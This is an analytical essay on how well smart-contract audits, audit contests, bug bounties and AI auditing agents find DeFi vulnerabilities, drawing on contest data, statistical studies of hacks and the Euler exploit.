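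### Comparing AI agents with finished audits

Unlike those two tests, a study that the audit firm Dedaub published in November 2026 compares AI agents with professional auditors. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes it. Dedaub took eight projects it had already audited, withheld the reports, and had AI agents review the same code. Each original audit had taken two to four people between 4 and 30 working days. Together, the audits had found 61 serious bugs, meaning those rated medium or above.

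Six of the projects used Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum contracts. On these, the typical agent found 23% of the auditors' serious bugs in June 2026 and 45% when Dedaub repeated the test with newer models in the autumn. The best purpose-built system improved from 40% to 60%. Across all eight projects, the agents together found 17 of the 22 bugs rated critical or high, but only 15 of the 39 rated medium. According to Mansouri, the medium bugs that AI still misses tend to involve business logic, accounting and the project's own specification. To find these, a reviewer has to know what the designers wanted.

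The cheapest approach, giving a leading model a short request to audit the code, cost roughly $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines. Dedaub's most elaborate system did better but cost about $756 for the same amount of code. By contrast, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using AI models to find logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and found that the simplest methods did best. Either way, a first review is now cheap enough that projects have little excuse to skip it and a thief can afford to run one on every project.

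The agents also found 16 serious bugs that Dedaub's auditors had missed, two rated high and 14 medium. The agents found 48 serious bugs in all, and the auditors had already found 32 of them, or 67%, which is one measure of how well professional auditors do. Since the auditors found 61 serious bugs, the capture-recapture formula estimates a total of 61 × 48 / 32, or about 92. Auditors and agents together found 77, so about 15 should remain. The true number is probably higher, since the formula tends to underestimate.

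If this estimate is roughly right, the auditors found at most about two-thirds of the serious bugs in projects they had spent days or weeks examining. They would still have scored 100% in any test that used their own reports as the answer key. The estimate is shaky because it rests on eight projects and Dedaub's own judgement of which bugs were serious. Dedaub sells audits, so it benefits from Mansouri's conclusion that AI should not replace them, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much its auditors missed.

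Even a more complete answer key would contain only flaws that were already known. It would also tend to over-represent coding errors, because experts agree more easily that a check is missing than that a rule can be abused. A few controlled tests look beyond code, such as laboratory trials of auction rules and tests of a detector for misleading governance proposals. But a reviewer in a test usually has limited time, a modest reward and files chosen because they contain a flaw. A thief can wait months for a market to move or another protocol to change, and may profit from a combination of conditions that no experimenter would have thought to include.

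## What audit contests and bug bounties have found

Audit contests avoid one weakness of controlled tests because nobody chooses the flaws or knows how many there are. Reviewers also compete for money to find flaws in code that is usually about to go into use.

### How a contest runs

At Code4rena, the owner of a project put up a prize pool and published the code, along with its scope and a list of known issues that would earn nothing. Reviewers, called wardens, submitted each serious flaw separately and their minor ones in a single report. They had to explain a flaw well enough for a judge to confirm it without further research, and they could not discuss it in public until the final report came out. This secrecy protected the owner and made it harder for wardens to copy one another.

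The judge, an experienced reviewer who received a share of the prize pool, decided which submissions were valid and how severe each flaw was. Reports of the same underlying flaw counted as duplicates. If a report identified the flaw but missed its worst consequence, the judge could give it a quarter, half or three-quarters of the usual credit. The owner and the wardens then had 48 hours to comment before the judge's decisions became final. Code4rena paid the prizes and normally published the findings.

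Owners decided whether to fix the flaws found in a contest, so a flaw listed in a contest report does not count as caught until it is fixed. To keep the competition fair, owners agreed not to fix anything until the contest ended, except severe flaws in code already in use. Some then held a follow-up contest in which wardens checked the repairs.

### Dividing the prize

Code4rena's *Awarding* gives the formula for payment. If *n* people report the same high-severity flaw, each of them receives

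10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ / *n*

shares of the prize pool. For a medium-severity flaw, the 10 becomes a 3. Dividing by *n* splits the award among the finders, while the factor of 0.85 shrinks the award itself with each extra finder. If a share happens to be worth $1,000, a high-severity flaw pays as follows:

| People who report the flaw | Payment to each | Payment to the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
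| 2 | $4,250 | $8,500 |
| 3 | $2,408 | $7,225 |
| 5 | $1,044 | $5,220 |
| 10 | $232 | $2,316 |
| 19 | $28 | $536 |

In Code4rena's own example, the prize pool is $5,000 and reviewers report two high-severity flaws. The only person to find the first flaw receives $4,799, including a bonus for having a report chosen for publication. Nineteen people find the second, and most of them receive between $4 and $17.

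The award shrinks partly to stop people from reporting one flaw under several names. A sole finder who used two accounts would collect 8.5 shares in total instead of 10. Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution* describes a slightly gentler scale, on which two finders of a high-severity flaw get 4.5 points each and three get 2.7 each.

These formulas encourage people to look where others aren't looking, but they also make an obvious flaw hardly worth writing up. This probably does little harm, because a flaw that everyone else ignored would pay the full ten shares. Still, it means the number of reports can understate how many people noticed an easy flaw.

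### What wardens found

By the time Code4rena began to wind down, it had run more than 512 audits and collected 26,898 findings, according to API Evangelist's profile *Code4rena*. Of these, 1,607 were high-severity, or about three per audit. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts*, counted 1,361 high-severity findings in 352 contests between April 2021 and October 2024, or nearly four per contest. If the two counts are comparable, the other 160 or so audits produced only about 1.5 each. Project owners may have been submitting cleaner code by then, but the platform's total may also include small or private audits that Li and colleagues left out.

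The best source on the kinds of flaw involved is *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which examined 516 serious flaws from 2021 and 2022. Of these, 462 came from 113 Code4rena contests and 54 from published accounts of attacks and bounty reports on systems already in use. After the study excluded flaws that an ordinary outside user could not exploit, 341 contest flaws and 44 flaws in live systems remained.

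The researchers then listed every kind of flaw that 37 automated tools were designed to detect, and assumed that the tools worked perfectly. Even so, about 80% of the flaws in each group were beyond the tools' reach. This may make the tools look worse than they were, since developers could have run them before the contest and fixed whatever turned up. Zhang and colleagues sorted the flaws that the tools could not detect into seven types:

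| Type | What goes wrong | Share of 271 contest flaws | Share of 35 flaws in live systems | Contest flaws with only one reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price oracle manipulation | The contract relies on a price that a trader can distort | 6% | 34% | 75% |
| Erroneous accounting | A formula for interest, fees or balances is wrong | 27% | 9% | 59% |
| ID uniqueness violations | Two users or assets can pass for the same one | 16% | 3% | 43% |
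| Inconsistent state updates | One record changes but a related record does not | 18% | 11% | 53% |
| Privilege escalation | An unexpected series of actions gets round an access check | 9% | 23% | 57% |
| Atomicity violations | Two processes that should stay separate interfere with each other | 8% | 6% | 57% |
| Implementation-specific bugs | The error is peculiar to one project | 16% | 14% | 46% |

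Price oracle manipulation was the rarest type in contests and the most common in live systems. It was also the type wardens found hardest, judging by how few of them reported each case. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many such flaws get past reviewers and cause losses later. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Wardens found only 16 flaws of this type, so the 75% represents 12 flaws. The study also did not follow the contest projects to see what flaws thieves later found in them. Thieves may also prefer price manipulation because it pays well.

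Accounting errors show the reverse pattern. Wardens found 72, but only three of the 35 flaws in live systems were accounting errors. Finding one usually takes knowledge of the financial product involved, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a large and varied crowd often includes someone who has it. This is some of the better evidence for open review, although the same caution about comparing different projects applies.

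### How much rested on one person

Across all types, about 54% of the serious contest flaws had only one reporter, and about a quarter had three or more. Since so many had only one reporter, it seems likely that reviewers missed many others.

A formula from the statistician Anne Chao, originally meant for counting species, gives a rough minimum for the number missed. If *f*₁ flaws have exactly one reporter and *f*₂ have exactly two, the number with none should be at least about

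*f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

Unlike the two-reviewer formula, this formula allows for some flaws being harder to find than others. The published percentages correspond to about 165 flaws with one reporter and 66 with two, out of 306. The minimum number of missed flaws is then 165² / (2 × 66), or about 206, so the wardens found at most about 60% of the total. The estimate is shaky. Wardens had little reason to report easy flaws, and a team's submission counted as one report, both of which would make flaws look harder to find than they were. But the formula also leaves out any flaw that no warden had a chance of seeing, which would make the estimate of missed flaws too low.

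Some of the findings may also have been harmless. OpenZeppelin checked part of the EVMbench collection and found four flaws that were rated high-severity but did not meet its criteria for being exploitable.

Consensys Diligence found that the number of people credited with findings in each contest nearly doubled over about three years, growing by a little more than one a month. But the smallest group that could have made all the findings stayed the same size, so most of the extra people must have been repeating what others found. An owner could not have saved money by inviting only that smaller group, because nobody knew beforehand who would be in it.

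Skill helped predict who would find flaws that nobody else reported. When one of the ten highest-ranked wardens made any findings in a contest, the flaws that only that warden reported made up about 9% of the contest's total on average, with a high-severity flaw counting three times as much as a medium one. This figure is probably somewhat high, since Consensys Diligence ranked the wardens using results from the same contests. Even so, an owner could miss a noticeable share of the findings if one of these wardens didn't take part.

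### Flaws that earlier reviews had missed

OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, offered $1 million in a Code4rena contest for its new trading protocol, Seaport, in May 2022. Trail of Bits had reviewed the code that spring without finding significant flaws. Contest participants found a high-severity one in how Seaport recorded partly completed orders. Seaport stored the completed portion as a fraction, and very large numbers in the fraction could lose digits. An order could then appear less complete than it was, and the seller could sell more than intended.

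The contest for zkSync, a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply, shows how much one person can matter. The network was already running and had already been audited. Len (2024) reports in *On The Limitations of Audit Competitions* that zkSync put $1.1 million of its $5 million security budget into the prize, and that a participant called xuwinnie won more than $500,000 of it, a record at the time. Under the prize formula, nobody could earn that much from flaws that many others had reported, so most of the money must have been for serious flaws that few or no other participants found, even with one of the largest prizes on offer.

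An ethical hacker found another such flaw in the token contract of Redacted Cartel, a DeFi project, and earned a $560,000 bounty. The contract recorded how many tokens each owner had allowed other people to spend. When it updated this record, it looked up the wrong person's allowance, so a stranger could gain permission to spend someone else's tokens. According to Zhang and colleagues, several rounds of auditing and automated scanning missed the flaw because reviewers could notice it only if they understood what the allowances were for.

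### Criticisms and replies

Writing for Runtime Verification, a firm that sells audits, Len argued that too many contests were competing for too few good reviewers. In August 2024, the five main platforms had ten contests open at once. The last four, all on the same platform, had averaged 5,342 lines of code and run for two or three weeks. Nobody could study all ten properly, so some might have attracted only beginners.

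Prizes also affect which code people read. Len points out that wardens do best by looking for severe flaws in their specialty and then moving on to the next contest, which may leave the duller parts of a project unread. Payments for common minor flaws could fall below $1, and nobody gets paid for working out the best repair.

Contests also had drawbacks beyond the expense of the prize pool. One lead developer told Len that answering wardens' questions took most of their working time for two weeks. Publishing code before launch may also let competitors copy it. Len recommends spending at most half of a small project's initial security budget on contest prizes, and a smaller share for larger projects. Len also recommends that an audit firm review the design first, then return after the contest to help with repairs and check the whole system again.

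Zellic, which owned Code4rena, took almost the opposite view of thoroughness, arguing that a small team of auditors has to choose between hunting for critical flaws and trying to catch everything, whereas a crowd will report problems of every kind. It also said that previously unknown wardens regularly outperformed established auditors. Code4rena gave wardens some reason to be thorough by paying 10% of the pool for serious flaws as a bonus to whoever found the most of them, including those that others also found. To reduce repeated questions, most contests had a bot that answered from the project's documentation.

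The two sides agree on more than this suggests, because Zellic also recommended combining a contest with a private audit. Neither side has published a test of whether wardens read all of the code. Len's argument about incentives is convincing but incomplete, because a warden is most likely to be the only finder of a flaw in code that everyone else has neglected.

Zellic later dropped the platform's fees and offered prize pools that returned some or all of the money if nobody found a serious flaw. Owners could then hold a contest at little risk, but wardens who carefully read good code might earn nothing, so they would have had reason to choose projects that looked badly written and skip the others. Zellic said it could afford free contests because it made its money from private audits. The largest public source of contest findings therefore depended on one firm's willingness to pay for it.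 When Code4rena decided to close, Immunefi, a bounty platform for blockchain projects, agreed to help move Code4rena's bounty customers over, according to TodayOnChain's *Immunefi to absorb Code4rena bug bounty customers after shutdown decision*.

### Bounties after launch

Bug bounties apply the same principle after launch, except that the owner pays for each flaw instead of dividing a fixed pool. By June 2024, Immunefi's customers had paid more than $100 million for over 3,000 reports, according to The Block's *Web3 bug bounty platform Immunefi surpasses $100 million in ethical hacker payouts* (2024). The average was about $33,000 per report.

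Contests appear to be much cheaper than bug bounties. The 113 contests that Zhang and colleagues studied offered $6.7 million in total. Even if all of it went to the 341 serious flaws, that is less than $20,000 each. But a flaw that remains after launch may have survived several reviews, so it is likely to be harder to find, and it threatens money that people have already deposited.

Zhang and colleagues used their seven types as a guide in reviewing other projects and found 15 critical flaws that could have caused losses of up to $22.5 million. They earned $102,660 for these findings, less than 0.5% of the potential losses. In the first half of 2022, the 28 attacks in their collection caused $265 million in losses, while the 16 bounty reports earned $14 million, including $10 million for one finder.

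Bounty platforms can also help catch flaws in code that many projects share. Immunefi alerted OpenZeppelin to a critical flaw in TimelockController, the part of its widely used code library that delays approved changes. OpenZeppelin had previously rewarded friendly hackers informally, but after this report it set up a standing bounty of up to $25,000.

### AI entrants and AI-written reports

In 2025 AI agents began to compete successfully for bounties. A tool from the company XBOW reported 285 vulnerabilities and became the first non-human to top the US leaderboard of HackerOne, the largest general bounty platform, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, attributed this to checking every finding with ordinary software instead of relying on a language model to verify it. HackerOne's annual figures include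 more than 560 valid submissions from fully autonomous agents, according to BetaNews' *The rise of the ‘bionic hacker’*.

Other people sent in AI-written reports without checking them. The software company Elastic received 600 to 850 bounty reports a year until AI-generated ones rose sharply in the first half of 2026. Its analysts spent most of their time on reports they eventually closed without action. According to Splunk, this kind of pressure also led the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, to stop paying for reports, Superthread to close its bounty, and Winston AI to suspend its public one.

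HackerOne's submissions reached a record in March 2026, up 76% over the year, according to TechIntelPro's *HackerOne Introduces h1 Validation to Help Enterprises Manage Surge in AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities* (2026). Submissions later passed that record. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that third-quarter volume was 130% higher than a year earlier. Projects with open-source code received especially many duplicate reports because different researchers were running AI tools on the same files.

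HackerOne now requires proof of identity from anyone submitting to a paid bounty. Its AI agents handle close to half of all reports, closing those that look like clear spam, duplicates or non-issues. Lee, who runs this part of the company, writes that the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simple cases, and that a person reviews the decision if the researcher objects. In October the company validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. This is encouraging, but the figure would omit any real flaw that an agent wrongly closed as spam, unless somebody reopened the report.

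The contest organizer Code4rena threatened to suspend wardens who submitted a lot of "LLM-generated nonsense". In September 2025, Zellic's *Introducing V12* announced that the company would run its own AI auditor on contest code and treat everything it found as a known issue. Wardens would earn money only for flaws the AI had missed. This is a sensible way to combine two methods with different strengths, but it would make later contest results hard to compare with earlier ones, since the easier flaws would no longer count as wardens' findings.

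Live contests were also a harder test for AI than old ones. In March 2026 Cecuro (2026), which sells a specialized AI auditor, reported that five agents using Claude Opus 4.6 produced 93 findings in three open contests, none valid. The same model had found almost half of the flaws in old contests when Peng and colleagues tested it, but that test did not penalize false alarms. Cecuro had a commercial reason to publish a poor result for a general-purpose model, and three contests are a small sample. The result is also out of date as a measure of ability, since newer models did much better in Dedaub's autumn tests. But somebody would still have had to read all 93 reports, which is a real burden when anyone can enter and writing a report takes almost no effort.

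## Statistical studies: are reviewed systems hacked less often?

Contest and bounty records show how many flaws reviewers found, but not whether reviewed systems end up safer than unreviewed ones. Several researchers have studied this by comparing DeFi protocols' audit histories with lists of later hacks, and the simplest comparisons give opposite results.

### Opposite results from simple comparisons

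Zhou and colleagues' 2022 survey of DeFi attacks, also titled *SoK*, covered 776 protocols. By the end of April 2022, attackers had hit 23 of the 563 audited protocols (4.1%) and 33 of the 213 unaudited ones (15.5%). Zhou and colleagues conclude that an audit can make an exploit about four times less likely.

*Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2023) found the reverse in a larger sample. The October 2025 version draws on nearly 10,000 audit reports and more than 300 breaches, and its main analysis covers 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 46% of the protocols were audited before launch, and about 4% of all the protocols were hacked within six months of launch. The odds of a hack were roughly 36% higher for audited protocols, even after adjustment for features such as size, oracle use and type of service. If audits made no difference,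 a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 20.

Audits probably don't make code easier to rob. The likelier explanation is selection, in which owners who expect trouble are the ones who pay for audits. Landsman and colleagues compare audits to police stations, which are more common in high-crime neighbourhoods but don't cause the crime. About 25% of audited protocols relied on an oracle, compared with 12% of unaudited ones, and 34% ran on several blockchains, compared with 16%. Lending protocols were more likely to have audits, and their odds of a hack were about four times those of otherwise similar protocols. After six very large thefts, new protocols that used oracles became about five percentage points more likely to hire a leading auditor.

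Selection can also make audits look more effective than they are. A careful, well-funded team is more likely both to hire an auditor and to write good code, so its protocol might have been safe without the audit. Zhou and colleagues did not adjust their count for this, so the fourfold difference can't be taken as the effect of auditing.

### Any audit against none

One remedy is matching. Landsman and colleagues estimated each protocol's likelihood of having an audit from its recorded features, then paired audited protocols with unaudited ones that had been about equally likely to have one. In the resulting 1,425 pairs, the audited and unaudited groups had very similar recorded features. For instance, 17% of the audited protocols and 18% of the unaudited ones used an oracle.

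In the matched sample, the odds of a hack were still 16% higher for audited protocols, but the margin of error runs from 18% lower to 62% higher. So if the matching worked, audits in general did not prevent most hacks. But matching can balance only recorded features. For example, two lending services may have the same deposits and number of followers while one has much more intricate code, and its owner would know that when deciding whether to pay for an audit.

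Another remedy, called an instrumental variable, relies on an outside event that leads some owners to get an audit for reasons unrelated to their risk. The ideal would be a lottery for free audits. Suppose that winning raised the chance of having an audit by 50 percentage points and lowered the chance of a hack by one point. Since only half of the winners got an audit because of the lottery, those audits must have lowered the risk by two points on average. The owners' judgement of their risk would not distort this result, because the winners would be drawn at random.

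Nobody has assigned audits by lottery, so Landsman and colleagues looked for events that might have had a similar effect. In August 2022, the FBI warned investors to check whether a DeFi protocol had had an independent audit. The researchers expected the warning to matter most for DAOs, whose token holders can demand an audit. DAO-run protocols launched after the warning were 11 percentage points more likely to have one.

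They conclude that an audit "has no impact on the probability of a security breach", but their estimate is far too imprecise to support that conclusion. For a protocol with a 4% risk, the margin of error includes everything from an audit removing nearly all of the risk to an audit raising it to about 96%. The matched pairs are better evidence, despite their limits.

### Leading auditors and bounties

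The same study is more favourable to leading auditors and to bounties. Landsman and colleagues call an auditor "top-tier" if it ranked among the three largest by recent market share, so the label measures popularity, not skill. Their bounty category combines standing offers such as Immunefi's with contests such as Code4rena's, which makes it the closest thing in the study to open review. The main estimates are as follows:

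| Comparison | Published coefficient | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Top-tier audit against no audit, adjusted for recorded features | 0.371 | Odds of a hack 45% higher |
| Top-tier against other auditors, corrected for who buys audits | 0.173 | No clear difference |
| Top-tier audit, using ChatGPT's release as the outside event | −1.710 | A 4% risk falls to about 0.03% |
| Top-tier audit, using differences between blockchains | −1.541 | A 4% risk falls to about 0.05% |
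| Bounty, comparing different protocols | −0.004 | Risk 0.4 percentage points lower |
| Bounty, comparing each protocol with itself over time | −0.017 | Risk 1.7 points lower |
| Bounty, using ChatGPT's release | −0.279 | Risk 27.9 points lower |

The favourable results for top-tier auditors are too good to believe. In the ordinary comparison, their clients were hacked at least as often as other protocols. If the audits had removed more than 99% of the risk, about half of those clients would have been hacked without an audit. Three top-tier firms had audited Poly Network before it lost about $600 million in August 2021.

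The problem is probably the outside event, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Landsman and colleagues reasoned that teams with public code on GitHub could then do more of their own checking and had less need for an expensive auditor. Such teams did become 17 points less likely to hire one. But the method works only if ChatGPT affected these teams' risk solely through their choice of auditor. ChatGPT would have lowered their risk directly if it also helped them check their code, and raised it if it led them to release more hastily written code. Landsman and colleagues also found that updates to the teams' code fell sharply on days when ChatGPT was down, which shows how much the teams relied on it.

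They then used the same event to study bounties, which also became more common among GitHub projects. Because the event changed both auditors and bounties, it can't isolate the effect of either. The two results are also hard to reconcile. The auditor estimate implies that GitHub projects launched after ChatGPT's release suffered more hacks than expected, while the bounty estimate implies that GitHub projects suffered fewer after the release. Both could be true, since one analysis compares new launches and the other follows protocols month by month, but then ChatGPT's release must have affected hacks in ways the method doesn't allow for.

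The check based on differences between blockchains does not use ChatGPT. It assumes that protocols on blockchains with many DAOs get more scrutiny from their communities and so buy fewer top-tier audits. But that scrutiny could itself prevent hacks. The sample is also small, with only 192 protocols, about eight of which would have suffered a hack at the study's overall rate of 4%.

Landsman and colleagues also report that top-tier audits significantly reduced the size of losses. Two smaller samples show a significant reduction, but the main ChatGPT analysis does not, with an estimate of −5.488 and a standard error of 5.145.

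The size of the bounty effect is just as implausible. About 200 protocols suffered hacks over nearly 100,000 protocol-months, a risk of roughly 0.2% a month, or a little over 1% in half a year. A bounty can't have lowered a typical protocol's risk by 28 percentage points, or even by 1.7.

Two patterns in the data could make bounties look effective even if they did nothing. First, protocols often start a bounty after a theft. Landsman and colleagues estimate that a breach raises the chance of starting one within six months by 15 to 20 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. Comparing the same protocol before and after it starts a bounty would then show a hack followed by a quiet period. Second, nearly 80% of hacks happen within six months of a protocol's launch, but many bounties begin later, and the published list of controls does not include a protocol's age.

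Even so, all three bounty estimates agree in direction, and the recorded catches make it likely that bounties prevent some thefts. The finding for top-tier auditors is weaker because it appears only in the analyses that depend on an outside event.

### What auditors report and what thieves use

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compares the kinds of flaw that auditors report with the causes of real losses. It uses 23,818 findings from the public reports of 22 security firms and 218 thefts from January 2022 to March 2026, which cost $7.76 billion in total. Beyer works for Oak Security, an audit firm, and so has an interest in showing that most losses come from things auditors weren't asked to check.

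Errors in program logic, poor code quality and missing input checks made up 38% of the findings but caused only about 4% of the losses. Stolen private keys (the secret codes that control an account), phishing, compromised outside software and attacks on governance caused about half of the losses but hardly appeared in the findings.

Much of the mismatch comes from measuring thefts by dollars lost rather than by number. Logic errors made up similar shares of the findings (15%) and the thefts (17%), but the average theft that used one took $8 million. Phishing accounted for only 12 of the 218 thefts, but one of those cost the exchange Bybit more than $1.4 billion, or 18% of all the losses in the data.

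Audit findings and thefts would also be mismatched if audits worked well. A flaw that an auditor reports and the owner repairs counts as a finding but never causes a loss, so a type of flaw that auditors always caught would be common in their reports and absent from the list of thefts. Beyer's comparison can't distinguish this success from auditors spending their time on flaws that no thief would have used.

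The gap for price manipulation is harder to dismiss, since it made up 4% of the findings but accounted for 43 of the 218 thefts (20%). The contest records showed a similar gap. Reviewers may have improved since. Beyer found that the share of audit findings about oracles and prices rose from about 2% in 2022 to 6–7% in 2025. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* reports that flash-loan attacks, which often work by distorting a price, fell from 54% of DeFi losses in 2020 to under 1% in 2025. Immunefi has a commercial interest because it sells bounty services, and better oracles probably explain much of the decline, but the trend is what one would expect if designers and reviewers learn from well-publicized thefts.

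The apparent causes of losses also depend heavily on whether the data include centralized exchanges, which are ordinary companies that hold customers' cryptocurrency. Beyer includes them and attributes 71% of the losses in 2025 to attacks on people, keys, outside software or governance. Immunefi leaves them out and attributes 89% of that year's losses to flaws in the logic of individual protocols and 8% to stolen keys. According to Unchained (2026), the security firm Blockaid traced about 74% of funds stolen in the first half of 2026 to operational failures such as stolen credentials, although attacks on smart contracts were more numerous. Four incidents made up almost two-thirds of the total, so one or two large thefts can determine which cause appears largest.

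In Beyer's yearly figures, the share of findings rated critical or high fell from 22.7% in 2022 to 16.8%, 16.0% and then 15.0%. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes the share as stable at 15% to 17% in every complete year. Beyer notes that the number of firms publishing reports grew from 12 to 17 between 2022 and 2024, so the decline may reflect which firms published rather than any change in the code.

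Beyer lists the 12 biggest thefts from audited projects and says that nine, all but Nomad, Euler and Qubit, had causes outside the usual scope of an audit. The correct count is eight, because the same list attributes the $80 million theft from Fei and Rari to reentrancy, a familiar coding error. Even eight is too many, because it includes the vote that emptied Beanstalk and the forged proof that the BNB Bridge accepted, both of which exploited the system's own rules or code. Only the other six were purely thefts of keys or credentials, or deceptions of the people who held them.

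Another error in the data goes in the opposite direction. Beyer describes the $624 million theft from the Ronin Network as a theft of keys, but the 2022 total for key theft, phishing and similar attacks is only $502 million, so Ronin must be in a different category. Moving it to this one would raise the category's share of all losses from 50% to 58%.

### Why the audited share runs from 20% to 48%

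Published estimates of the share of hacked protocols that had been audited vary widely. Halborn, another firm that sells audits, puts it at 20%, while Beyer puts it at 48%. Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026), in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, show how much the answer depends on the meaning of "audited". They checked whether each victim had any public audit before the attack, and then whether any audit had covered the part the attacker used.

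| Source | Hacks included | Share with an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Halborn | The 100 largest, 2014 to 2024 | 20% |
| Zhou and colleagues' *SoK* | 56 protocols hacked by April 2022 | 41% |
| Beyer | 218 thefts, January 2022 to March 2026 | 48% |
| Gattermayer and colleagues, any earlier audit | 135 incidents, first half of 2026 | 50% |
| Gattermayer and colleagues, audit covered the part attacked | The same 135 incidents | 15% |

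Half of the victims over six months in early 2026, 68 in all, had a public audit. In 46 of these cases, the attack fell outside the scope of every audit. In 20, it succeeded against something that at least one auditor had been paid to examine, and the other two were unclear. This supports Beyer's general claim about scope with more careful evidence, though two of the three researchers work for ack3, a cybersecurity company.

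Halborn must define "audited" more strictly than Beyer or leave out some of the same thefts, though its web summary gives no definition. Halborn puts audited protocols' share of losses at 10.8% of $10.77 billion, or about $1.2 billion, but Beyer names 11 audited victims from before 2025 that lost a total of $1.9 billion. Each lost enough to belong on any list of the 100 largest hacks. Halborn's period also begins in 2014, when few projects could have bought an audit, and ends before the Bybit theft. Beyer counts Bybit as audited because an auditor had reviewed its contract, although the thieves deceived the people who approved its transactions.

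The audited share also depends on the year and on the length of the list. In Beyer's data, it was 70% in 2023 and 29% in 2025. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) cites two firms whose loss totals for the half-year were almost equal, at $972 million and $935 million, although one counted 207 incidents and the other 87. The longer list must contain many more small thefts, and small projects are less likely to have had an audit.

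These shares can show whether audits work only when compared with the share of all protocols that had been audited. Zhou and colleagues found that 41% of hacked protocols had been audited, compared with 73% of all protocols in their sample, which suggests that audited protocols were hacked less often. If only 20% of the sample had been audited, the same 41% would have suggested the opposite. Beyer and Halborn don't report what share of unhacked systems had been audited.

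### Does publishing the code help?

There is limited statistical evidence on whether letting everyone read the code helps, which is a separate question from whether audits work. Owners can't hide a smart contract completely, because most blockchains make the compiled program public (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2025, *Insecurity Through Obscurity*). They can only withhold the source code, the version that programmers write and can easily read. Some do so to protect business secrets or to try to deter thieves.

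In June 2026 the analytics firm Chainalysis reported that attackers had taken at least $36.7 million in six months from contracts with unpublished source code. According to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*, attackers now use AI models to turn compiled programs back into readable code, scan thousands of them and rank the most profitable targets. If so, withholding the source no longer offers much protection. It may even favour thieves, because they stand to gain more than bounty hunters from the extra work of recovering the code.

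Chainalysis's total of $36.7 million is weak evidence that secrecy is dangerous, because it doesn't include how much money the contracts with unpublished source held. Blockaid's estimate implies that about $277 million of the losses in the first half of 2026 came from something other than operational failures, and the $36.7 million is about 13% of that. Contracts with unpublished source lost money at a higher rate than the rest only if they held less than about 13% of the money at risk. They may well have held less, since most major protocols publish their source.

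The total also probably includes the $26 million theft from Truebit. Without it, the share would fall from 13% to about 4%. Truebit was an old protocol, and DL News' *Truebit hit by $26m exploit as attackers increasingly target older DeFi protocols* describes a wider rise in attacks on such projects. Its age may therefore explain the theft just as well as its unpublished code does. A fair test would compare published and unpublished contracts of similar age, size and purpose, and would also count the flaws that well-meaning readers reported in each.

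## Case histories of reviewed DeFi systems: flaws caught, misjudged and missed

Individual cases can explain how a competent reviewer came to miss a particular flaw, which averages over hundreds of protocols can't. Most of the well-documented cases are disasters, because owners and auditors publish long accounts after a large theft but seldom after quietly fixing a flaw.

### Euler: a repair that opened a larger hole

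Euler required borrowers to keep collateral worth more than their debts. If an account fell short, anyone could take over its debt and receive its collateral at a discount, which gave outsiders a reason to close risky loans quickly. But one function let borrowers give away their own collateral without checking whether they still had enough left, so a borrower could make an account fall short on purpose and collect the discount.

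That function existed only because an earlier flaw had been caught. In 2022 a pseudonymous bounty hunter called Kankodu reported that the first person to deposit in a new, empty market could lose the deposit to an attacker who distorted the market's internal exchange rate. Euler Labs thought an attack would probably have caused minimal losses. According to The Block's *Whitehat claims a bug fix inadvertently led to the $200M Euler attack*, Kankodu said the flaw could have let attackers withdraw all the tokens. Both could be right if the markets at risk held little money. Euler paid Kankodu $50,000, a twentieth of its top bounty.

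To repair the flaw, Euler gave every new market a small starting balance. Some existing markets needed a way to reach the same balance, so the developers added the donation function. Michael Bentley, the chief executive of Euler Labs, told The Block that the team discussed the repair briefly with Kankodu and shared it with other people who knew the protocol. Kankodu had just found a flaw that every auditor had missed, but he apparently raised no alarm about the change. Sherlock, the firm that both audited and insured Euler, then reviewed the repair, and Euler's token holders approved it.

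Kankodu dates the original report to July 2022, the month the repair went live, but Euler Labs puts it almost a year before the attack. If Kankodu is right, the design, audit and vote all took place within a few weeks.

Once the function was live, bounty hunters had a reason to read it, and so did blockchain developers whose projects had their own or their users' money in Euler. rekt.news' *Euler Finance* names eight other projects that the theft affected, including Angle, with more than $17 million at stake, and Balancer, with $11.9 million. Euler Labs sees these deposits as a sign of how much other developers trusted the protocol. That trust may have been part of the problem, since each team could reasonably assume that the auditors, the insurer and the other depositors had checked the code.

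The missing check was also hard to notice. The security firm Veridise explains that many lending protocols are not designed to enforce such checks automatically. Developers have to remember to add one to each function that can move money, and if they forget, the program still compiles and may pass its tests. Euler Labs adds that no ordinary user would want to endanger an account by giving money away. The repair did fix the first flaw, which is what a reviewer would naturally have checked.

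Poor incentives don't explain the miss very well, because Sherlock stood to lose millions of dollars, which most auditors working for a fixed fee do not. It agreed to pay Euler $4.5 million, according to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023). The policy's maximum was $7 million, but a limit tied to the size of Sherlock's own funds reduced it. (Euler Labs gives the cover as $10 million.) A $4.5 million payment is a strong reason to look carefully, though it was only about 2% of the loss, and an insurer with more at stake might have spent longer on the review.

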